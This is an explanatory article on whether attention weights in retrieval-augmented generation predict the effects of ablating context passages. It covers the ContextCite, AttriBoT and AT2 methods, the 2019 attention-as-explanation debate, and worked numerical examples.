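# How closely attention scores agree with ablation effects in retrieval-augmented generation

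## What the two scores measure and how their agreement is tested

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component called the retriever picks passages that look relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer with those passages, called the context, in its prompt. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They combined a retriever over 21 million hundred-word chunks of Wikipedia with a 400-million-parameter text generator. They wanted a system whose knowledge people could inspect and replace, which is hard to do with parametric memory, the knowledge a model stores in its weights during training.

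Putting a passage in the prompt does not guarantee that the answer comes from it. On Natural Questions, a dataset of Google search queries, Lewis and colleagues found that their system answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved document contained the correct answer, so it must have used indirect clues or parametric memory. Their system ran the generator on each document separately and then combined the results, which made it possible to see which document made each word likely. That information is not directly available when all the passages share one prompt, as they do in the work covered here. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that when a retrieved document overlaps with the model's training data, the model can write text that agrees with the document entirely from memory, and the output looks the same as if the model had used the document.

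Anyone who wants to check an answer, or find the passage that misled the model, needs a score for each source. A source is any unit of the context that receives a score, whether a token (a word or piece of a word), a sentence or a passage. One can score a source by measuring how much weight the model put on it while answering, or by removing it and seeing how the answer changes.

### Causing an answer and supporting it

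*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of attribution that are easy to confuse. Corroborative attribution identifies the sources that support an answer, whether or not the model used them. Contributive attribution identifies the sources that caused the model to give that answer.

Corroboration is a relation between two texts. A source corroborates an answer if it contains the answer word for word, paraphrases it, or logically implies it, whichever model produced the answer. Contribution is counterfactual and specific to one model. Worledge and colleagues first defined it for training data, as how the output would differ if the training set had lacked a given document. In an appendix, they suggest the version that matters for RAG, which is how the output would differ if the prompt had lacked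 a given text.

Corroborative and contributive attribution can disagree in both directions. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), the source of much of the terminology in this area, gives the example of a model that misreads a passage and answers wrongly. Nothing in the context supports the answer, so a corroborative method may return nothing, while a contributive method should return the misread passage. A passage may also state the answer but go unused because the model had already learned the answer in training. Attention scores and ablation effects are both meant to measure contribution. Human-marked evidence, the sentences that a dataset's annotators picked out as supporting the correct answer, is a corroborative standard, so a method can do well on it and still predict ablation effects badly.

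### Average attention

Current language models are mostly transformers, and in a transformer attention is the only step at which the computation for one token takes in information from other tokens. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, set out the standard form. Each layer contains many attention heads working in parallel. For every token, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position $t$ with the key at each position $i$ up to and including $t$, and turns the results into shares:

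$$a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors and $a_{t,i}$ is the attention weight. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

That makes a great many numbers. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) gives the example of a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, so 1,152 heads in all, and every one of them produces a weight for every pair of positions. To get one score per source, somebody has to pool them. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, add up the weights over the source's tokens and average over the tokens of the answer. Averaging the result over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads gives the score that this literature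 treats as the plain attention baseline, average attention:

$$A(s) = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \; \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{j=1}^{|Y|} \; \sum_{i \in s} a^{(\ell,h)}_{j,i}$$

In this formula $Y$ is the answer, $s$ is the source, and $a^{(\ell,h)}_{j,i}$ is the weight that head $h$ of layer $\ell$ puts on context token $i$ while the model generates answer token $j$. The score is nearly free, since the model computes these weights anyway in order to answer. (Some fast implementations never store them all, and then one has to recompute them.)

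The ContextCite paper sums over answer tokens where the formula above averages, which multiplies every source's score by the same number and doesn't change the ranking. Summing over the source's own tokens can change the ranking, because a long passage gets more weight than a short one simply by having more tokens. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, where the sources are regions of an image, avoids this by dividing by the number of tokens in the region. It isn't obvious whether that is right for text, because deleting a long passage also removes more text. The formula also weights all heads equally when it averages over them. Vaswani and colleagues observed that individual heads learn to perform different tasks, so there is no particular reason to think that all of them are equally informative about where an answer came from.

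### Ablation effects

An ablation effect is the change in the probability of the original answer when someone removes or hides one or more sources. Write the context $C$ as $d$ sources, and let $v$ be a list of $d$ zeros and ones, with a one for each source that stays and a zero for each that goes. With $Q$ for the question and $R$ for the original answer, the quantity to measure is

$$f(v) = p\left(R \mid \text{ABLATE}(C, v),\, Q\right)$$

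The answer $R$ stays fixed throughout. The experimenter gives the model the reduced context, the question and $R$, and records the probability the model assigns to $R$, rather than having it write a new answer. To score one sentence of a longer answer, the experimenter also includes the answer's earlier sentences in the prompt.

The simplest design is leave-one-out (LOO), which removes one source at a time:

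$$\Delta_i = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus s_i,\, Q)$$

*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) studies models that choose from a fixed list of options, and it subtracts the probabilities themselves rather than their logarithms. This doesn't change the ranking for a single question, because both versions start from the same full-context probability and grow as the ablated probability falls. It does affect averages over many questions, because a fall from 0.010 to 0.001 is large in logarithms but tiny in probability.

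LOO is slow because it needs one model run per source. In the examples that Cohen-Wang and colleagues drew from TyDi QA, a question-answering dataset whose contexts are whole Wikipedia articles, the average context had 166 sentences and the longest had 872. LOO also tests the removal of each source only when all the others are present. The alternative is to remove random subsets of sources, usually by keeping or dropping each one with probability 1/2, so that a given source is removed together with many of its neighbours.

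Should one expect attention weights to predict any of this? For a single head the link is exact. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026), a paper on which stored tokens a model can discard to save memory, works out what happens to a head's output $o$ when token $i$ disappears and the remaining weights scale up to fill its place. Leaving out a small constant that the paper adds for numerical stability, the change comes to

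$$o_{-i} - o = \frac{a_i}{1 - a_i}\,(o - v_i)$$

where $v_i$ is now the token's value vector. The attention weight is one factor in this product. The other is how far the token's value lies from what the head was going to output anyway. A token with a weight of 0.45 whose value nearly equals the output can vanish with almost no effect, while a token with a weight of 0.05 and an unusual value may matter more. And the formula covers one head in one layer with everything else held still. The effect on the answer's probability has to pass through all the later layers, which can amplify it or cancel it. High attention is therefore a reason to suspect a large ablation effect, and how often the suspicion is right has to come from experiments.

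### Deleting text and hiding it

"Removing" a source can mean two things. For ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the source's text and join the remaining text. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry leave the text in place and use an attention mask to set the weight on the source's tokens to zero in every head of every layer.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) argues that masking a token affects the remaining tokens in the same way as deleting it while keeping their position numbers unchanged. A masked token drops out of both the numerator and the denominator of the attention formula, which leaves ordinary attention over the remaining tokens. All the other operations in the network act on each position separately, so the remaining tokens have the same internal states at every layer in both cases.

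The only difference, then, is in the position numbers, and it can matter a lot. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested the effect of masking long stretches of irrelevant filler. In a retrieval task at 32,000 tokens, masking the filler lowered log-probability by 1.20 nats (natural-log units) and accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving it visible did no harm. The paper attributes this to the long gaps that masking leaves in the position numbering, which are of a kind absent from the model's training. The damage varied by model, and on one small model it was only 0.1 to 0.4 nats. Masking a single sentence leaves a far shorter gap and is probably harmless. It is less clear that masking half of a long context, as the random-subset designs do, is also harmless.

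*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) reports a related problem with pairs of independent source texts. Its estimate of how much one source told the model about the output was 0.819 bits per token when the other source was left out of the prompt, and 6.506 bits per token when the other source was masked. The paper recommends omission for independent sources and masking for conversations, where later turns respond to earlier ones. An error of the same size in every ablation would not change the rankings, but an error that grows with the amount of hidden text would.

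Retrieved passages are mostly independent of each other, which favours deletion as an ablation method, but sentences inside a passage can depend on each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a sentence about John, a sentence about Charlie, and a third about where "he" sometimes travels. Deleting the sentence about Charlie changes the referent of "he" from Charlie to John. A mask over all heads and layers has the same flaw, given the near-equivalence above. The ablation results still have value, but two papers that both report "ablation effects" may have measured slightly different things.

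### ContextCite's surrogate model

Random subsets raise a further problem. Each run of the model gives one probability for a whole combination of missing sources, and the user wants a score for each source. ContextCite gets from one to the other with a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to predict the effects of many ablations. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw $n$ random masks $v_1, \dots, v_n$. Each source stays with probability 1/2, independently of the rest.
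2. For each mask, delete the missing sources, run the model once, and record the probability $f(v_j)$ of the original answer. Convert it to the logit scale, $y_j = \log \frac{f(v_j)}{1 - f(v_j)}$. Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, whereas a straight line can, and logits take any value.
3. Fit a linear model to the pairs $(v_j, y_j)$ with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients:

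$$\min_{w,\,b} \; \frac{1}{2n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(y_j - b - \langle w, v_j \rangle\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

4. Read off the coefficient $w_i$ as the score of source $i$. It estimates how much the answer's logit rises when that source is present.

The penalty, with $\lambda = 0.01$ in the published experiments, pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, which is why the method needs few runs. Ordinary regression on a context of 98 sentences would need at least 98 runs to determine the coefficients. If only $k$ of the $d$ sources matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly as $k \log d$, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that usually only a handful matter. In their main illustration, Llama-3-8B (an open model from Meta) answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and 32 ablations suffice. Two sentences account for most of the answer.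 The measured probabilities fall into four clusters, one for each combination of those two sentences being present or absent, and removing both has about the same effect as the two separate removals added together, which is the additivity a linear surrogate requires.

Thirty-two extra runs per answer still require significant computation, although they can run in parallel and the same runs can be used for every sentence of the answer.

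LOO measures the effect of removing one source from the full context, while a ContextCite coefficient averages a source's effect over contexts that are missing about half of the other sources. The coefficient is therefore not an estimate of the LOO effect, even after adjusting for the difference in scale. The two scores give similar results when sources contribute separately, but they may differ when several passages repeat the same fact.

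### Two measures of agreement

Researchers mostly use two measures to compare an attribution method with ablation, and *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) still relies on the same pair. The top-$k$ drop removes the $k$ sources that a method $\tau$ scores highest and records the fall in the answer's log-probability:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop}(\tau) = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p\left(R \mid C \setminus \text{top}_k(\tau),\, Q\right)$$

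A bigger drop means the method found sources that mattered more. At $k = 1$, no method can beat LOO, because LOO has already tested removing each source on its own. This is not guaranteed at larger $k$.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the whole set of scores. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, devised it for training data, where each ablation meant training a model again on part of its data. They noticed that almost all attribution methods are additive: they treat the importance of a group as the sum of its members' importances. So any list of scores implies a prediction for any subset, and one can check those predictions. In the RAG version, the experimenter draws $m$ random masks, adds up the scores of the sources that each mask keeps, and compares those sums with the measured probabilities:

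$$\text{LDS}(\tau) = \rho\left(\{f(v_1), \dots, f(v_m)\},\; \{\langle \tau, v_1 \rangle, \dots, \langle \tau, v_m \rangle\}\right)$$

The symbol $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings and ignores the sizes of the numbers, so it can compare attention shares with log-probabilities. It is 1 when the orders match, around 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when they tend to run in opposite directions. The drawback is that a method scores lower whenever the sources interact, even if it gets every single-source effect exactly right.

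### A worked example

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the retriever returns four passages: a long history of the town, a short notice giving the date, a report of the opening ceremony, and a piece about a different bridge. The numbers below are invented, and the attention scores add up to 1 for convenience. Real scores for the passages add up to less, because the model also attends to the question and to the words it has already generated.

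| Passage | Average attention | Rank | LOO log-probability drop | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Town history | 0.45 | 1 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 2. Notice with the date | 0.30 | 2 | 3.1 | 1 |
| 3. Opening ceremony | 0.15 | 3 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 4. Another bridge | 0.10 | 4 | 0.1 | 4 |

If the answer had a probability of 0.90 to begin with, removing the notice would bring it down to about 0.04, and removing the town history only to about 0.74. The ranks differ by 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the rank correlation between the two columns of scores is

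$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,(4 + 1 + 1 + 0)}{4\,(4^2 - 1)} = 0.4$$

Attention ranks the town history first, so its top-1 drop is only 0.2 out of a possible 3.1. If the effects add up, its top-2 drop, from removing passages 1 and 2, is 3.3 out of a possible 3.5. A method gets most of the credit for placing the decisive passage anywhere among its first $k$, so when a paper reports only the top-5 drop, a high value doesn't show that the method ranked that passage first.

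For the LDS, keep the assumption that effects add up and take four masks, each of which keeps two passages:

| Passages kept | Sum of attention scores | Rank | Log-probability lost | Rank (least lost first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.60 | 2 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.45 | 3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 3.3 | 4 |

The differences in rank are 1, 1, 2 and 0, so the LDS is 0.4, which matches the earlier figure by coincidence. Adding the two remaining pairs, 1 with 4 and 2 with 4, lowers the LDS to 0.2. Scores from a few masks on one question are noisy, so evaluations average over hundreds of questions.

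The pooling rule can also determine whether the scores agree. Suppose the town history is 400 tokens long and the other passages are 100 each. Dividing each attention score by the passage's length gives 0.0011, 0.0030, 0.0015 and 0.0010, which puts the passages in the same order as LOO. With other lengths, the same division could just as easily have reduced the agreement.

All of these calculations judge attention against ablation, but researchers disagree about what the results mean. One view is that raw attention is an unreliable substitute for ablation, because average attention came close to ContextCite on one model and did poorly on another. A second view is that attention is a good substitute with a suitable weight for each head, which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry learn from ablations. The third is that ablation is an incomplete standard because, as *Cited but Unused* (2026) observes,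 removing a passage changes little when the model can get the same answer from another passage or from memory.

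## The case that raw attention is an unreliable stand-in for ablation

Doubts about attention are older than RAG. In 2019 many language systems processed text one word at a time with a recurrent network, which produced a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer then gave each hidden state a weight, and a classifier made its decision from the weighted sum. With only one set of weights, researchers didn't have to decide how to pool a thousand heads. They often coloured the input words by weight and presented the result as an explanation of the decision.

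### The 2019 dispute

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with leave-one-out ablation. They deleted each word in turn, measured how much the model's output changed, and compared the resulting ranking of words with the ranking by attention weight. They used Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On questions about CNN news articles, which averaged 761 tokens, the mean $\tau$ was 0.16. Ignoring ties, this means the rankings agreed on 58% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. On bAbI, a set of artificial reading exercises, $\tau$ was 0.23 for questions that need one fact, 0.11 for two facts and 0.31 for three. Most of the classification tasks scored between 0.3 and 0.45, but sorting posts into hockey and baseball gave only 0.05 for one class and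 0.14 for the other.

Leave-one-out (LOO) scores agreed much better with gradients than with attention, with a correlation more than 0.2 higher on average. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in a word's input vector.

Jain and Wallace also replaced the attention weights while holding everything else fixed. In one negative film review, the trained model put much of its weight on "waste". A very different set of weights, which emphasized "was", gave practically the same output. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. They argued that if two incompatible sets of weights lead to the same decision, neither set explains why the model made it.

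Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this conclusion depends on what one means by an explanation, and they proposed four tests of their own. They objected in particular that the swapping experiment treats the weights as free-standing numbers. In a trained model the weights follow from the hidden states, so a set that someone finds by searching may be one that the model would never produce. (Jain and Wallace had already conceded that the trained attention layer might rate their alternative weights as unlikely.)

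The objection is a good one, but it doesn't invalidate the correlations with LOO. *Attention is not not Explanation* describes those correlations as a test of whether attention is consistent with other measures. It is reasonable to deny that an explanation has to pass this test, but a lower-compute replacement for ablation does have to pass it, because its only requirement is to agree with ablation.

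Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tried an easier test. They left the text unchanged, set one attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and reran only the classifier, so that earlier processing of the words could not affect the comparison. On four datasets of topic labels and review ratings, the item with the highest weight nearly always had a bigger effect than an item picked at random. In most of the exceptions, the two weights were nearly equal.

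Serrano and Smith found that zeroing the highest attention weight changed the decision in only 9% to 14% of test cases, depending on the dataset, in models that typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. They suggest that any one of several sentences was often enough for the decision, which would be a limit of ablation as much as of attention. Zeroing either of two weights often had almost the same effect, even when the weights differed by 0.4. They also removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. For 10 of the 16 models that mixed words together before the attention layer, ranking by gradient required fewer removals than ranking by weight in over half of the test cases. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

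### Average attention on language models

All these models sorted texts or picked an answer with one attention layer, so the results may not hold for a transformer that writes its answer. The main comparison for such models is in the ContextCite paper. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took up to 1,000 examples each from TyDi QA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several short documents, mixed with irrelevant ones) and CNN DailyMail (news articles to summarize). The average context had 42 sentences in HotpotQA and 32 in CNN DailyMail, far fewer than in TyDi QA. Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, a smaller model from Microsoft, wrote the responses. The researchers split each response into sentences and attributed each sentence separately to the sentences of the context.

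The ContextCite paper compared its method, using 32 to 256 ablations per response, with average attention, leave-one-out (LOO), the size of the gradient for each source, and the similarity between the embeddings of a source and of the response sentence. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and the similarity score is computed from embeddings alone, without the model that wrote the answer. The paper measured the top-$k$ drop for $k$ = 1, 3 and 5, and the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

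With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat every one of these baselines. Average attention came close to it on Llama-3-8B, even though attention needs no extra runs of the model. But attention did poorly on Phi-3-mini, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues concluded that it is not consistently reliable. They also tested a third small model, Mistral-7B, and another dataset, MS MARCO, which pairs Bing searches with text from a retrieved web page. ContextCite stayed ahead of the baselines in these tests and in a smaller comparison on Llama-3-70B.

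We would expect ContextCite to beat attention on the LDS, because it fits its scores to random ablations and the LDS tests scores on random ablations. The main evidence against attention is that the same attention formula, on the same three datasets, was nearly as good as a dedicated method on one model and bad on the other.

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, compared cheap methods with exact LOO on much larger models. AttriBoT is a collection of shortcuts for approximating LOO, and to judge them they computed the real effects for Llama 3.1 70B and for Qwen 2.5 72B, a model from Alibaba. They used about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets:

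| Dataset | Context | Unit of source | Average number of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Wikipedia article, cut to ten paragraphs | Sentence | 50 |
| HotpotQA | Several short documents | Sentence | 41 |
| QASPER | Research paper on language processing | Paragraph | 38 |

Their measure of agreement covers only the sources that matter most. They use a statistical test for outliers to identify the sources whose LOO effects are far above the rest, then use average precision to measure how near the top a method ranks them. If there are three such sources and a method ranks them 1st, 2nd and 5th, their share of all sources ranked up to each of those points is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, which averages to 0.87. Ranking them 4th, 5th and 6th would give 0.38. The final score is the mean over all questions.

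With Llama 3.1 70B, no baseline matched exact leave-one-out (LOO) more closely than AttriBoT's shortcuts while using less compute. One baseline was attention, summed over each source's tokens and over all heads and layers. With Qwen 2.5 72B, attention scored about 10 points higher than with Llama, and it was the only baseline to outperform AttriBoT at a given level of compute. Liu and colleagues call its performance with Qwen surprisingly good.

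When a model has smaller models in the same family, shortcuts for leave-one-out ablation (LOO) weaken the main argument for attention, which is that it takes almost no extra compute. Liu and colleagues gave the large model's answer to a smaller model from the same family and ran LOO on the smaller one. On HotpotQA, the resulting effects correlated with those of Llama 3.1 70B at 0.94 when the smaller model had 8 billion parameters and at 0.88 when it had 1 billion. These are Pearson correlations, which depend heavily on the few largest effects, so they don't show that the smaller model ranked the unimportant sentences correctly. A small model from a different family worked somewhat less well. Another shortcut removes whole paragraphs first, then tests single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. Combining such shortcuts made LOO more than 300 times faster, so that scoring an answer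 took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it.

In both comparisons, how well attention performed depended on the model, and neither paper identifies a property that would let a user predict this in advance. This is the best argument for distrusting raw attention, because the only way to find out whether it works for a given model is to run the ablations it was supposed to make unnecessary. A user could run them once, on a few hundred questions, and use attention from then on. That would avoid many further ablations if the agreement on the test questions carries over to new ones, but the differences between datasets are a reason to be careful about assuming so.

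Attention scores that agree poorly with ablation when summed over a source's tokens might agree better when averaged. The attention baselines in ContextCite and AttriBoT both use the sum. *AttnTrace* (2025), which traces an output back to malicious text in the context, describes a baseline that uses the average. The choice probably matters less for sentences than for retrieved passages, which can differ much more in length.

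### Noise among the unimportant sources

Jain and Wallace pointed out a weakness in their own measure, which correlates attention with leave-one-out (LOO) effects over all words. Most words in a long text have almost no effect on the output, so their order is close to arbitrary, and the correlation counts differences in that order as disagreement. Attention and LOO might still agree well about the few words that matter.

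Im, Oldfield and colleagues found signs of this problem with a different score, Integrated Gradients, in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (October 2026). They studied how two models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, reason about ethical dilemmas when the user suggests that the person describing the dilemma is in the wrong. They trained a small module to edit the model's internal state at every token so that the model would behave as if the suggestion were present, or absent. They scored each edit with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from no edits to full edits, then switched off individual edits to see whether the scores had predicted the effects.

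For each response they tested the five edits with the largest scores and five random ones. The median Spearman correlation between score and effect was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. When they included every token, in ten responses per model, the correlation was lower, and they suspect that noise among the many tokens with low scores is the main reason. The experiment involved neither attention scores nor retrieved passages, but the problem is a general one. (The ten-edit design also makes a high correlation easier to get, because half of the edits come from the extreme end.)

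A short calculation gives an idea of how large the distortion can be. Take a context of 42 sentences, the HotpotQA average, of which two matter. Suppose attention and LOO both put those two on top, in the same order, and order the other 40 independently of each other. The expected Spearman correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{40^3 - 40}{42^3 - 42} \approx 0.14$$

It falls to 0.04 with 166 sentences, the average for TyDi QA. Two methods could therefore agree on everything a user cares about and still look almost unrelated.

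This only partly defends attention against the 2019 results. Jain and Wallace replied that the same noise should also have lowered the correlation between LOO and gradients, which was clearly higher than the one between LOO and attention. They also found much better agreement with attention in a simpler model given the same texts. Still, the figure of 0.16 on the CNN articles probably understates how well attention identified the important words.

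This defence applies much less to the later comparisons. The top-$k$ drop depends only on a method's highest-scoring sources, and average precision depends only on where the decisive sources rank. When attention does badly on those measures, its highest scores have gone to the wrong sentences. The defence applies partly to the LDS, because uneven attention across irrelevant sentences does disturb its sums.

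The size of the sources also matters. The 2019 experiments scored single words. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used words instead of sentences as sources, ContextCite itself got a lower LDS on a reading test called DROP. They suggest that an answer may depend on many individual words, and that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. Weak agreement for words therefore doesn't necessarily mean equally weak agreement for passages.

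### Why a weight can differ from an effect

Noise aside, there are mechanical reasons for a source to have a high weight and a small effect, or the reverse. One is the value vector, which can already separate a token's weight from its effect on a single head's output $o$. To follow that effect through to the answer, let $y$ be the answer's log-probability and let $g$ be the gradient of $y$ with respect to $o$, which captures how the rest of the network responds to a small change in this head's output. When token $i$, with weight $a_i$ and value $v_i$, disappears, $y$ falls by approximately

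$$\Delta y_i \approx \frac{a_i}{1 - a_i}\; g \cdot (v_i - o)$$

An attention score includes only the $a_i$ term of this expression. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.40 and a $g \cdot (v_i - o)$ of 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.10 and a $g \cdot (v_i - o)$ of 3. Removing the first lowers the log-probability by about 0.07, and removing the second lowers it by about 0.33.

The dot product can also be negative. A passage that supports a different answer may get a lot of attention, and removing it would then make the original answer more likely. Attention weights are never negative, so an attention score can't show whether a passage made the answer more or less likely.

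Serrano and Smith's finding about gradients fits this account. The gradient of the output with respect to a weight is $g \cdot v_i$, which includes the content of the value and what the later layers do with it. Their ranking by gradient ignored the size of the weights, yet it did far better than the ranking by weight and came close to a ranking by the product of the two. Im and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction when they used the size of each edit as the score. Its correlation with the ablation effects was 0.36 for Gemma and 0.53 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.58 and 0.68 for Integrated Gradients.

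Raw attention is also unreliable because, by the time an attention layer reads a position, that position no longer holds only its own word. Jain and Wallace attributed their low correlations to this. In a recurrent network, every hidden state can contain information from every other word, so a weight on the state for "waste" is not quite a weight on the word "waste". As a control, they tested a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer. In that model, the correlation between attention and LOO was about 0.375 higher on average. The correlation with gradients rose from 0.20 to 0.48 on the CNN questions, and from 0.17 to 0.84 on the two-fact bAbI questions. However, the simpler model was markedly worse at answering questions.

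A transformer mixes information across positions too, at every layer. Information from a retrieved passage can move into the tokens of the question, or into a line break, before the model starts writing. Answer tokens that then attend to the question are using the passage without attending to it. Im and colleagues found something like this in their two models, where much of the influence of the user's suggestion ran through the tokens of the question and through filler such as indentation, line breaks and punctuation. Replacing the internal states at those positions with the states from a run under the other prompt closed 16.2% of the gap between the two conditions for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. Across their tests, replacing the states at the chosen positions closed between 2.3 and 8.1 times as much of the gap as doing so at the same number of random positions. Deleting the suggestion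 from the prompt cuts off all these routes, whereas attention from the answer to the words of the suggestion measures only the direct one.

Attention rollout, a method from Abnar and Zuidema that the ContextCite paper includes as a further baseline, tries to follow the indirect routes. It averages the heads within each layer to get a matrix $A_\ell$ of weights between all positions, and then multiplies the matrices from the first layer upwards:

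$$\tilde{A}_\ell = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} A_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2} I\right) \tilde{A}_{\ell-1}$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection, which carries each position's state to the next layer unchanged. In the final product, the entry for an answer token and a context token is the share of influence that reaches the answer token from the context token by any route. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found rollout less effective than plain average attention, although it should help if mixing is the main problem. This is probably because rollout still ignores the values and treats all heads in a layer alike. Multiplying dozens of such averages also tends to give all answer tokens similar scores, which don't help tell their sources apart.

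The averaging of heads is a problem in its own right. Take a model with 1,152 heads and suppose that only ten of them look up the answer. Each of the ten puts a weight of 0.80 on the decisive passage and nothing on a long irrelevant one. The other 1,142 heads do unrelated work, and each puts 0.02 on the decisive passage and 0.05 on the long one. The averages are

$$\frac{10 \times 0.80 + 1142 \times 0.02}{1152} \approx 0.027 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1142 \times 0.05}{1152} \approx 0.050$$

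Average attention is almost twice as high for the irrelevant passage as for the relevant one, although the ten heads that matter all give more attention to the relevant one. My guess is that if models differ in how many heads do this kind of lookup, the same average could work on Llama-3-8B and fail on Phi-3-mini.

Unlike the other two problems, this one has an obvious remedy, which is to stop averaging. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* keeps all 1,152 scores for each image region as separate inputs to a learned predictor of ablation effects, and Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry do much the same for text, with one learned weight per head. The arguments against raw attention therefore don't yet show that attention weights can't be used to predict ablation effects.

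### Models and contexts outside the comparisons

The language models in the ContextCite and AttriBoT comparisons all date from 2024 or earlier, and Phi-3-mini, where attention did worst, is the smallest of those that wrote the answers. Attention could do better or worse on larger or newer models. The 10-point difference between Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which are nearly the same size, suggests that size isn't the deciding factor.

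The contexts were short by current standards. Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only examples that fit in Llama-3-8B's 8,192-token window, and the QASPER contexts in AttriBoT averaged 4,116 tokens. The tasks were question answering and news summarization, and attention may well be more reliable for one than for the other.

Perhaps more important for RAG, Cohen-Wang and colleagues filtered TyDi QA, and Liu and colleagues filtered SQuAD 2.0, so that the context always contained the answer. Real retrievers often return passages that are on topic but don't answer the question. A model might attend heavily to such passages while answering from memory, and attention and ablation scores could differ most in those cases.

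## The case that attention predicts ablation effects once heads are weighted

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry attribute the poor results of average attention to the averaging rather than to the attention weights. Their method, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), gives each head its own weight and fits those weights to the effects of real ablations. If the resulting scores predict ablation effects for answers outside the training set, attention did contain the information needed to predict them.

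### Fitting one weight per head

Let $A_{\ell h}(s)$ be the attention that head $h$ of layer $\ell$ puts on source $s$, pooled over tokens as in average attention. AT2 scores the source by a weighted sum over heads:

$$\tau_\theta(s) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

If every $\theta_{\ell h}$ equals $1/LH$, this is average attention. The fitting starts from these equal weights, so any improvement over average attention comes only from changing them.

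Like ContextCite, AT2 assumes that effects add up. Its prediction for a mask $v$ is the sum of the scores of the sources that remain, which one can rearrange by head:

$$\hat f_\theta(v) = \sum_i v_i\, \tau_\theta(s_i) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h} \sum_i v_i\, A_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

The inner sum is the total attention that one head put on the surviving sources. It comes from a single run with the full context in place, whichever sources the mask removes. The ablated run supplies the number to predict, which is the logit of the original answer's probability. The loss is the negative Pearson correlation between the two, computed over the $m$ masks of each example and averaged over $n$ examples:

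$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{e=1}^{n} \text{corr}\left(\left\{\hat f^{(e)}_\theta(v_j)\right\}_{j=1}^{m},\; \left\{\log \frac{f^{(e)}(v_j)}{1 - f^{(e)}(v_j)}\right\}_{j=1}^{m}\right)$$

The question about the bridge shows how this works. Suppose the model has only two heads. Head A puts 0.10, 0.55, 0.20 and 0.15 on the four passages, and head B puts 0.80, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05 on them. Their averages are the attention scores from the earlier example, with the town history on top. For the same four masks, and with log-probabilities in place of logits to keep the numbers familiar, the totals are:

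| Passages kept | Head A | Head B | Average | Log-probability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 3.2 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 3.3 |

The answer's remaining log-probability correlates at 0.98 with head A's totals, at −0.05 with head B's, and at 0.46 with the average. The fit would therefore shift nearly all the weight to head A, and the notice with the date would rank first.

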